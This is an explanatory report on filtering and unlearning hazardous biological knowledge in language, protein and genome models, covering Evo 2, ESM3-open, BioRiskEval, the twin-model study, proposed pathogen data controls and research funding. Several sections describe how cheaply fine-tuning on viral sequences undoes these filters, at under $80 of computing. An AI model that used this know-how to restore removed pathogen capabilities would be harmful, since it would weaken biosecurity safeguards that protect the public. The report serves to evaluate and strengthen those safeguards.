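θ stands for the model's weights and N for random numbers. α controls how much of the original the damage replaces, and β the strength of the noise. The damaged model then learns to copy the unlearned one. More damage makes the lost knowledge harder to restore but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as perfect filtering in the small language and arithmetic tests. It used 60% to 80% of the computing power and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

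The results were weaker on Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, where the team tried to remove the knowledge that WMDP tests. With α at 0.25, the method made biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to restore but lowered the general exam score by 4.88% on average, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. With α at 0.6, the value the team had used to compare methods in the small tests, the model scored no better than chance on the exam.

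The team blames Gemma's weaker results on too little repair training. It could train on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion Google used to train the model. In the small tests, repairing that much damage took 20% to 35% of the original training data, which for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly to companies that already plan to distill a model, since they would only have to add the unlearning step.

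## Filtering in protein and genome models

Biologists also train language models on proteins and DNA, and some developers leave viruses out of the training data to make it harder to design a dangerous one. Public databases label each sequence with its organism, which makes such a filter easier to build than one for text, but also easier to undo, because anyone can look up what is missing. Between late 2025 and October 2026, three research groups measured how much protection these filters give. Some of the people involved now want to control access to the data itself.

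### Language models for biology

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string in an alphabet of 20 letters. DNA needs only four. A protein or genome model learns from millions of such strings much as a chatbot's model learns from text, by predicting letters it can't see. Evolution tends to weed out proteins that don't work, so a letter that the model finds very unlikely at some position would probably do damage there. Researchers can use this to estimate the effect of a mutation without an experiment:

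score = log p(mutated letter) − log p(original letter)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to a letter at that position. A very low score suggests a harmful mutation. These predictions help researchers interpret patients' genetic variants and choose which new proteins to make. They could also help someone pick changes that make a virus more dangerous.

Some models can also write new sequences. Researchers used the genome model Evo 2 and other tools to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to ScienceBlog, 16 of the designs they built in the laboratory, about 5.6%, copied themselves and suppressed the target bacteria. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* points out that a sequence on a computer is still several steps from a threat, because somebody has to make the DNA, assemble it correctly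 and test the result.

In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says she is concerned about these specialist models, not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT or Claude. Developers usually release the specialist models openly, and the models are small enough for a university laboratory to modify.

### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

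The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in Palo Alto, and the chipmaker NVIDIA developed Evo 2 with Stanford University, UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco. They trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* reports that the release included the weights, the training code and the training data.

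The developers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of bacteriophages. They wrote that they did not want to spread "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". In their tests, Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses. According to NVIDIA, the earlier Evo model had the same exclusion.

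Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a Stanford professor of medicine, and her group advised the project on responsible development and release. She and Pannu co-authored *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the version published in *Nature*. Pannu had earlier advised the WMDP consortium, which thanked her in its paper.

ESM3-open is the public version of a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale. Its developers removed from its training data sequences unique to viruses and all sequences, viral or not, from the US government's list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. In their own tests, the data filter made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly changed its results on other proteins.

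### BioRiskEval

Wei, Che and colleagues published the earliest of the three tests in the autumn of 2025, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. The thirteen authors list Scale AI, Princeton, the University of Maryland, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety as their affiliations. Five of them had worked on WMDP: Nathaniel Li, Summer Yue, Zifan Wang, Mantas Mazeika and Dan Hendrycks. Boyi Wei and Peter Henderson had helped expose the weaknesses of tamper-resistant training, and Zora Che had led the comparison of eight unlearning methods. Seth Donoughe and Jasper Götting of SecureBio had worked on the Virology Capabilities Test.

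Their evaluation, BioRiskEval, covers three abilities. The largest part measures how well a model predicts the sequences of viruses that infect humans, using more than 10 million sequences from a public database. The measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(correct letter))

A perfect model has a perplexity of 1. For DNA, a model that guesses among the four letters has a perplexity of 4.

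Another part compares a model's mutation scores with laboratory measurements of about 156,000 mutations. It uses a rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² ÷ (n · (n² − 1))

where n is the number of mutations and d is the difference between a mutation's rank in the model's list and its rank in the laboratory's. A ρ of 1 means that the two lists are in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The last part, which is much smaller, covers the prediction of virulence, or how severe a disease a virus causes. It has only 369 examples, all of them influenza strains tested in mice.

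The researchers applied BioRiskEval to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 before and after fine-tuning it on viral data. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one H100 chip, the model predicted sequences from a viral species absent from its training data about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. The fine-tuning data included close relatives of that species. Excluding a single dangerous species from a dataset therefore does very little if its relatives remain.

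The model did much worse at larger evolutionary distances. When the researchers held back a whole genus (a group of related species), longer training lowered perplexity by about 20% in one viral family, but perplexity remained higher than for harmless DNA. In the other family, longer training made no significant difference.

Fine-tuning also raised the mutation scores' average correlation with the laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164. This took about 29 chip-hours, which would cost around $116 at $4 an hour. It brought Evo 2 close to ESM-2, an older protein model whose developers did not filter out viruses. But 0.164 is a weak correlation, so the filter had removed an ability that even the unfiltered ESM-2 barely had.

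The researchers also trained simple probes on Evo 2's internal activations without changing the model. The probes predicted mutation effects and virulence about as well as probes trained on a model that had seen unfiltered data. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a blog post for Princeton by Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025), says some of the dangerous knowledge never went away. That wording may mislead, because Evo 2 never saw the excluded genomes. More likely, the chemistry of other organisms' proteins also applies to viral ones, and the probes, which learned from thousands of laboratory measurements, could use that. If so, this is an experimental example of a problem that critics of unlearning had described in theory, in which a model uses what a developer left in to work out what the developer removed.

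### The Johns Hopkins test

In November 2025, six researchers at Johns Hopkins, Oxford and Stanford published *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues), a smaller study testing the safeguard on the same Evo 2 model. Two of the six, Hernandez-Boussard and Pannu, had also worked on Evo 2.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans and another on bacteriophage genomes. The second copy served as a control, to show whether any improvement came from the human viruses or just from more training on viruses. They held out 12 human viruses for testing.

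| Version of Evo 2 | Median perplexity, viruses used in training | Median perplexity, viruses kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The model learned the 110 genomes well but gained little on the others. Its perplexity of 3.55 is still close to the 4 expected from guessing, and the difference from the control was not statistically significant.

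The group also tested how well the three versions could predict which mutations would help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape antibodies. None of them had trained on that virus. The researchers measured how often each version ranked a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen other mutation, which it would do half the time by guessing. The version fine-tuned on human viruses did so 59% of the time, while the other two did no better than chance. An existing program built for this one task reached 80%.

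This is weak evidence of danger, and Black and colleagues claim only that fine-tuning can restore some abilities "to some degree". Because of hardware limits, they shortened the stretch of DNA that the model could process at once from about a million letters to 4,096, so they may have underestimated what it could do. They tested only prediction, although the ability to write new viral sequences is probably the greater worry. They also doubt that average scores are the right measure of risk, because a person trying to cause harm can tolerate many failed designs, while a vaccine has to work.

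The group removed some details of its methods from the paper and shares its code only on request. Its results also can't show how much the filter originally achieved, because nobody has trained a version of Evo 2 on data that includes the excluded viruses.

### Twin models with and without viruses

The October 2026 study by Maiwald and colleagues filled that gap by training matching models from scratch. Its twelve authors included seven from UK AISI, others from Oxford, SecureBio and the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, and two independent researchers. Lennart Justen of the Broad Institute was also a WMDP author, and Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook of Oxford had also worked on the Johns Hopkins test.

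The team used the design of ESM-2, which researchers at Meta published in 2023, and trained it at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters on a British public supercomputer. Each model saw about 315 billion tokens. The researchers defined six groups of proteins, each contained in the one before it:

| Tier | Proteins in the group | Did the team train models without them? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and close relatives in other organisms | Yes |
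| 1 | All viral proteins | Yes |
| 2 | Proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Yes, except at 3 billion parameters |
| 3 | Proteins of viruses that infect humans | Yes, except at 3 billion parameters |
| 4 | Proteins of viral pathogens of concern | No, testing only |
| 5 | Influenza A proteins | No, testing only |

In the tests, the models had to fill in hidden amino acids, predict the effects of mutations, and identify which distant parts of a protein chain touch when the protein folds. Because every filtered model had an unfiltered counterpart of the same size, the difference between their scores shows the filter's effect.

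### The effect of size

Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in missing parts of viral proteins. On other proteins, the average prediction error changed by at most 0.008 nats, which is less than a 1% change in perplexity. The largest filtered models were slightly better than their unfiltered counterparts at predicting contacts in non-viral proteins. A developer could therefore filter viruses out of a protein model's training data with almost no loss of performance for people who work on other proteins.

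Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, as Rathi and Radford had found for medical text. From the smallest model to the largest, the models' correlation with measured mutation effects in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were removed from the training data. On non-viral proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

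The table below shows the losses on viral proteins when the team removed all of them (tier 1), and the computing cost of undoing the broader tier 0 filter. The costs assume a price of $4 per hour for an H100 chip. The costs for mutation prediction and the smaller models come from applying the researchers' conversion rate to their computing totals.

| Parameters | Loss in mutation prediction (correlation) | Loss in contact prediction (percentage points) | Cost to restore sequence prediction | Cost to restore mutation prediction |
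|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | Not significant | No clear loss | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 35 million | Not significant | No clear loss | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | Not significant | 1.58 | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 0.068 | 1.70 | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | 0.124 | 2.80 | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

Broader filters raised the error on viral proteins further, but with sharply diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, leaving out only the proteins of human-infecting viruses removed 0.11% of the entries and raised the error by 0.102 nats, an increase of about 11% in perplexity. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries (4.8%) and raised the error by 0.161 nats, or about 17% in perplexity.

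The averages also hide large differences between viral families. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the lost ability to predict sequences, counting only families with enough test data. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation predictions got worse. For the influenza family, the loss was just 0.018.

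This is probably because the unfiltered models were good at retroviruses and poor at most other viruses, so the filter had little else to remove. ESM-2 is weaker on viral proteins than several other protein models. The influenza result therefore does not show how well a filter would work on a model that is good at influenza. It does show that a developer could filter out every virus, report a clear average loss in performance, and still have barely changed performance on influenza, one of the viruses most associated with pandemics.

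### Recovery for under $80

The researchers counted a filtered model as recovered when it matched its unfiltered counterpart. At 3 billion parameters, recovery took 12 to 20 chip-hours of fine-tuning on the removed proteins and cost $47 to $79. That is less than 0.5% of the computing power used in the original training, as estimated by the usual rule of thumb. Recovery made the 650-million-parameter models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but not enough to deter someone interested in viruses.

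Larger protein models cost more to restore, even as a share of what their original training cost. Rathi and Radford had found that this share shrinks with size in text models. In protein models, filtering leaves larger models with a wider gap to close, which outweighs their faster learning. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become an obstacle for much bigger models. That seems optimistic for the sizes now in use. If the cost kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, restoring a protein model as large as the biggest Evo 2 would cost only about $1,000.

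Training on harmless data also restored part of the lost ability. When the team fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, but only 33% on a separate set of measurements. In *Deep Ignorance*, training on Wikipedia articles had left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. The two results fit the idea that proteins share general rules, whereas encyclopedia articles on unrelated subjects contain no information about virology.

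The costs exclude finding and preparing the data, which the team considers reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. The team trained each model only once and for fewer steps than Meta's original ESM-2, and the filter's effect was still growing when training stopped. The tests also don't measure harm directly, and there is no accepted method for converting a change in correlation into a change in outbreak risk.

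The researchers did not release the weights of any of their models, the filtered or removed data, or the fine-tuning code. They reason that their main result, the low cost of undoing the filter, could itself be hazardous information, but that developers and governments need to know it. EleutherAI, by contrast, had released its 18 *Deep Ignorance* models. Other groups can check the October study because the paper describes the training in detail and the sequences are public, but they would have to pay to repeat the training.

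### Controlling the data

A developer's filter can't do much alone if anyone can download the missing sequences and put them back for $80. One alternative is to restrict the data, and the most detailed plan for doing so is in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). Doni Bloomfield is a law professor at Fordham University, and his eight co-authors include all six people who ran the Johns Hopkins test.

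In *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026), an interview for the legal publication Lawfare, Pannu and Bloomfield trace the idea of data governance to a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on early safety rules for genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers then endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. *Scientists: AI Could Misuse Bio Data, Design Harmful Viruses* (Newsmax, 2026) gives the impression that all of them wrote the companion article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), which has 12 authors.

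The plan sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what a model could learn from them:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals | Users with verified identities |
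| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance |

For the two highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would run their programs there and take away only results that had passed a check. British and American health researchers already use such systems for patient records, but not to train large AI models. Training them would need far more computing power and a ban on taking away the weights of models trained on the most hazardous material.

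Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. They object to leaving enforcement to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), because the agency also funds the research. NIH safety rules often apply only to institutions it funds, but the board's rules would also cover private companies. Jaime Yassif writes that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, has long supported managed access of this kind.

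The October study gives the plan some support. When the team removed only some viral families from the training data of a model with 650 million parameters, performance declined mostly on those families. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that the models needed data from a family to predict its sequences well and could not readily make up for missing data by learning from other viruses. BioRiskEval similarly found that generalizing from one genus to another was difficult. Controlling access to data on a well-chosen family could therefore limit what outsiders can teach a model. However, Maiwald and Crook helped write the data proposal, so the study is not an independent endorsement.

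The proposal would also not have prevented the $80 recovery, because it covers only new data and the study's sequences are already public. It could be more effective for laboratory measurements that link a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility, which are expensive to produce and still fairly scarce. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a dangerous model would most need this data. They acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this approach keeps improving.

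### The cost to researchers

Vaccine designers and virologists need the data that the proposal would restrict, most urgently during an outbreak, when the case for restricting it may also look strongest. The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that causes a significant and continuing outbreak, but this helps only if somebody can make the decision within days. The restrictions would still apply before an outbreak, when researchers might use the data to prepare.

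Scientists have reason to worry about delays, because NIH committees can take months to answer a request for human genetic data. Researchers have also complained that some refusals seem arbitrary or aimed at unpopular lines of study. Appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues accept these complaints and propose guaranteed response times, appeals to a neutral body and rules clear enough that a scientist can classify a dataset before collecting it. Their own draft rules are not yet that clear. They use phrases such as "reasonably anticipated", which Bloomfield and colleagues criticize in existing research rules, and they leave it to the board to specify the viral families and amounts of data.

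Some of the proposed security would be intrusive, such as the facial recognition and the tracking of typing and mouse movements at the upper levels. The authors concede that keeping data hidden while researchers use it may be very difficult or impossible. Because secure systems are expensive, they ask Congress to pay for a shared one that small laboratories could use. The *Science* article adds that the rules should not shut out researchers from poorer institutions and countries.

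Pannu argues that legitimate researchers should keep their access, but that nobody should post such data where no one can track who downloads it. Such limits might make open release of models easier to defend, because developers would have less reason to fear that strangers could restore what a filter removed. The limits depend on other countries, since a dataset that one of them publishes is available everywhere. If Congress does not act soon, Bloomfield and colleagues want NIH and its foreign counterparts to start with their own rules.

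## Who pays, and what governments supply

The October 2026 study of protein models ran on a supercomputer that the British government pays for. The WMDP benchmark and *Deep Ignorance* relied more on private donors, companies and fellowships. The researchers thank many of these supporters by name but don't say who paid some of the largest bills.

### What the researchers acknowledge

Li and colleagues acknowledge three sources of funding in the WMDP paper, all of which supported individual researchers. Alexander Pan, one of the two lead authors, had a Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, runs the fellowship, which is named after a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. MATS supported Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and Shashwat Goel. Dombrowski also had support from the Long-Term Future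 Fund, which distributes donations to people who work on long-term risks.

These three people are a small part of the author list. The benchmark cost $200,000 or more. Li and colleagues don't say who paid, but the money probably came from the budgets of the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI.

*Deep Ignorance* used a different source of computing power for each stage. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, donated the processors that EleutherAI used to develop the filter. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained the models under a computing contract worth $476,000. They ran the attacks on Isambard, a British cluster. They thank the Met Office and GW4, an alliance of four British universities, for maintaining it.

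In their acknowledgments, O'Brien and colleagues don't say who paid for the contract. They thank Prime Intellect, another company that rents out computing power, for fixing hardware problems during pretraining, so the contract may have been with that company. Kyle O'Brien also received some personal support from the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, England.

The protein study has the simplest funding. Maiwald and colleagues thank only Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol operates and the government funds through its research agencies. Private donations probably also supported the study indirectly, because Aaron Maiwald lists among his affiliations SecureBio, which depends partly on donations.

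### What one *Deep Ignorance* model costs

Researchers usually estimate the computing needed to train a language model with

operations = 6 · parameters · tokens

The formula gives about 2.3 × 10²² operations for 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues measured about 3.14 × 10²² because their program saved memory by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them, which raised the 6 in the formula to 8.32.

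Each of their H100 chips performed 558 trillion operations per second on average, a little over half of the maximum that Nvidia states. The time for one model is therefore

chip-hours = 3.14 × 10²² ÷ (5.58 × 10¹⁴ · 3,600) ≈ 15,600

With 128 chips, that takes about five days. At $4 per chip-hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues assume, one model costs about $62,500. A group using the standard formula with the same chip speed would budget only $45,000. The cost is proportional to the rental price, which varies.

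Testing a filter requires two models, so the smallest useful experiment at this size costs about $125,000. At $4 an hour, the $476,000 contract would have paid for seven or eight complete models.

The *Deep Ignorance* team saved money by reusing the long first phase of training. The four models it released from the end of that phase would cost about $227,000 in total. Each 50-billion-token second phase would add less than $6,000, so the team could try several filters cheaply at that stage. The rest of the contract may have gone to trial runs and hardware problems, or the team may have paid more than $4 an hour.

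Filtering costs more money than its 0.83% share of the computing suggests. O'Brien and colleagues ran the filter on 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost about $11,500. That is 18% of the price of training one model. The classifier probably used the chips much less efficiently than pretraining did, and renters pay for chip time whether or not the chips are busy. A developer can spread this cost over every model it trains on the filtered data, and better software might reduce it.

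These sums are small for an AI company. Training OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $8.4 million at the same price. A nonprofit with a large grant or a generous supplier can afford a few *Deep Ignorance* models, but a typical university group would struggle without donated or public computing. Even an Anthropic fellow's computing budget, about $60,000, would not quite cover one model.

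Larger models would be too expensive for most nonprofits as well. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same amount of text would cost more than $600,000, or over $1.2 million for a pair. Developers usually train larger models on more text, which would raise the cost further. Few outside groups could afford to run the tests that Rathi and Radford want on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

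Protein models are much cheaper to train. Maiwald and colleagues trained 23 for their main comparison. By the standard formula, together they took about as much computing as one *Deep Ignorance* model, and they would cost roughly $80,000 at the rate the researchers use to price fine-tuning. The low cost helps explain how the team could study the effect of model size so systematically.

### Grants from Open Philanthropy

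Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has the clearest public record of any private funder in this field. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014. It has worked closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

The table covers about $26 million in grants to organizations and programs involved in this research. It is incomplete because it omits Open Philanthropy's support for the Center for AI Safety in April 2023 and MATS in November 2023.

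| Recipient | General support | Specific purposes | What the specific grants were for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $7.03 million | $1.43 million | Philosophy fellowship, workshop and competition prizes |
| SecureBio | $4.00 million | $5.48 million | Biotechnology risks, detection of pathogens, tests of AI models |
| EleutherAI | – | $2.64 million | Research on how models work internally |
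| MATS | – | $3.03 million | Research costs of one cohort and a program extension |
| ERA | – | $2.34 million | AI fellowships in 2025 |
| Sculpting Evolution group, MIT | $0.26 million | – | – |

None of these grants was specifically for hazardous-knowledge removal. General support may have paid for some of this research, since the recipient decides how to spend it, but the grant records can't show how much.

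The Center for AI Safety received $5,160,000 in November 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022). In October 2023, Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended another $1,866,559 as an "exit grant" to cover about a year of the Center's operations while the funder withdrew. The Center released the WMDP benchmark five months later. Paying the benchmark's full $200,000 cost from the exit grant would have used about 11% of it.

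The timing makes it harder to argue that Open Philanthropy directed the Center's work on hazardous knowledge. The funder had already decided to end its support when WMDP appeared, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) came out about six months after the exit grant was due to run out. The Center's other large grant from Open Philanthropy had little to do with removal. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* puts it at $1,433,000 and lists a fellowship for philosophers, prizes for safety competitions, and a workshop on how well models withstand attacks.

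SecureBio's largest listed grant was $4 million from Open Philanthropy for three years of general support. Another, of $1,420,937, paid for research on Open Philanthropy's broader concern with advanced biotechnology. The grants for detecting pathogens also total $4 million. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2025) lists $3,430,000 for a program that sequences genetic material to give early warning of a pandemic, and Open Philanthropy gave $570,000 to a related project led by Jeff Kaufman.

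The two grants specifically for testing AI models were much smaller. One was $18,550 for SecureBio's public dashboard of test results (Good Ventures, *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard*, 2025). The other was $37,000 from Open Philanthropy to compare AI models' performance on the VCT with that of a group of experts working together.

The second grant addressed a weakness in the VCT. The original comparison used virologists working alone, but people in laboratories rarely solve problems that way. A virologist who has never seen a particular fault can ask a colleague who has. A group's score would therefore better show what a model adds to an experienced laboratory, though it would be less useful for judging how much the model helps a beginner with no colleagues to ask.

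Removal research can be hard to separate from neighboring work, as the EleutherAI grant shows. Open Philanthropy gave $2,642,273 over four years for Nora Belrose to study interpretability, or how models work internally, and to hire other researchers. In 2023, Belrose and Stella Biderman worked with others on a way to erase a concept, such as gender, from a model's internal signals. Li and colleagues cite that method as one forerunner of their own, and O'Brien and colleagues thank Belrose for discussions. But the grant was for interpretability, and *Deep Ignorance* was a separate project that began with Biderman's idea.

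Fellowships are another indirect source of funding. Open Philanthropy gave $2,321,550 for the research projects of MATS's winter 2024–2025 cohort and classed it as "capacity building", which means bringing more people into a field. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2026) lists another $709,567 in October 2024. Some of this money may have reached people who worked on unlearning, but it paid for the whole program, and fellows and mentors chose the topics.

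Open Philanthropy gave ERA $2,344,072 for its 2025 AI fellowships, and *Deep Ignorance* came out that year, but that doesn't prove that the grant paid for O'Brien's fellowship.

Open Philanthropy gave the smallest amount in the table, $264,000, to the MIT group led by Kevin Esvelt for its research and related activities. This group has a closer connection to WMDP because Esvelt co-authored the benchmark.

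### What governments supply

The British government has mainly contributed researchers. *Deep Ignorance* has ten authors and the protein study has twelve, and seven on each paper list UK AISI as an affiliation. The institute is part of the government's science and technology department, and its website includes the study by Maiwald and colleagues among its own research on chemical and biological risks.

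Researchers don't usually list their salaries in acknowledgments, so this support is easy to overlook. It may well be worth more than the computing. Training the main protein models at commercial rates would have cost about $80,000, which would not employ seven specialists for long.

UK AISI has had much more money than the nonprofits in this field. In April 2023, the government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute. That figure doesn't show how much the institute spends on removing knowledge, because most of its work is on other things. The institute also gives grants through its Alignment Project, which opened in 2025 with £15 million from the institute and partners including Anthropic. The project supports research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control, which is a different problem from keeping weapons knowledge out of a model.

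Public support also gives researchers some freedom from the companies whose methods they test. Seven government employees could spend months finding out that it takes less than $80 to undo a popular safeguard, without having to sell a product or keep a developer's goodwill. But they answer to ministers, who can change the institute's priorities. When the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, some researchers feared that the institute would neglect AI harms unrelated to security, though work on biological weapons fits the new name at least as well as the old one.

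Elsewhere, governments have mostly supported testing, through SecureBio's award from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its European contract. This money helps pay for measurements of hazardous knowledge that removal projects can use, but it doesn't fund building or attacking removal methods. The acknowledgments for WMDP, *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study list no US government body.

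UK AISI is the only government institute whose staff helped write the main removal studies, so public research on removal depends heavily on one country's budget. The United States has more to gain from this research than Britain, because American companies build most of the models that would need it.

### Do a few funders set the agenda?

Grant records partly support a common criticism of AI safety research, that a few like-minded donors decide which risks get attention. Four of the eight main organizations in this field are nonprofits or training programs, and Open Philanthropy funded all four. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Buterin fellowship have other donors but share Open Philanthropy's concern with catastrophic risks. Moskovitz is also linked to the commercial side, since Anthropic named him among its investors in 2021.

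The grants show little sign of direct control. Open Philanthropy gave much of its money as general support, whereas a funder that wanted to promote removal would presumably have paid for it by name. But funders can also influence a field without giving instructions, by choosing whom to support. A donor worried about pandemics will look for organizations that already share that worry, and those organizations will then have the staff to write tests and recruit others. People who think fraud or surveillance is the more urgent misuse of AI may never get an equivalent benchmark.

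This could help explain why removal research focuses so heavily on biology. But governments and AI companies had their own reasons to worry about biological weapons. The donors may have helped create that consensus or merely shared it, and the grant records can't show which.

The records also make philanthropy look more important than it is, because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants while companies rarely disclose what they spend on filters, tests or staff. Scale AI put its own staff on WMDP, and Anthropic and OpenAI studied filtering with their own staff and chips. The OpenAI Foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio's detection arm, nearly twice as much as all the SecureBio grants in the table combined.

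Corporate funders also have interests in the research, though different ones from governments. The Frontier Model Forum is funding an experiment on whether AI helps beginners do advanced biology in a laboratory. One group gets help from AI and the other can use only the internet. Removal research rests on the assumption that information from a model makes such a difference, so this is one of the most useful studies to fund. The Forum's member companies would benefit from a finding that AI gives little extra help. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts will review the findings and decide when to release them, which protects against leaks of dangerous details but may delay publication.

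Shared funding has not produced agreement, which is the best evidence against the critics. The Center for AI Safety supplied computing power for tests that exposed faults in its own unlearning methods. Some UK AISI employees worked on *Deep Ignorance* and others on the protein study, which cast doubt on filtering. But these researchers share an interest in hazardous knowledge, and none set out to ask whether the whole subject deserves less attention.

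Coefficient Giving now wants to advise many philanthropists instead of relying mainly on one couple. This would not necessarily make the funded projects more varied, because the donors would all take advice from the same organization. A research agency or a foundation with its own specialists would be more likely to choose different projects.

The price of pretraining probably limits outside criticism more than any donor's opinions do. Anyone with a few chips can download a model and test an unlearning method. Testing a new data filter requires two models, one trained with the filter and one without. An outside researcher would need at least $125,000 to train a pair the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, or a developer willing to release both versions.
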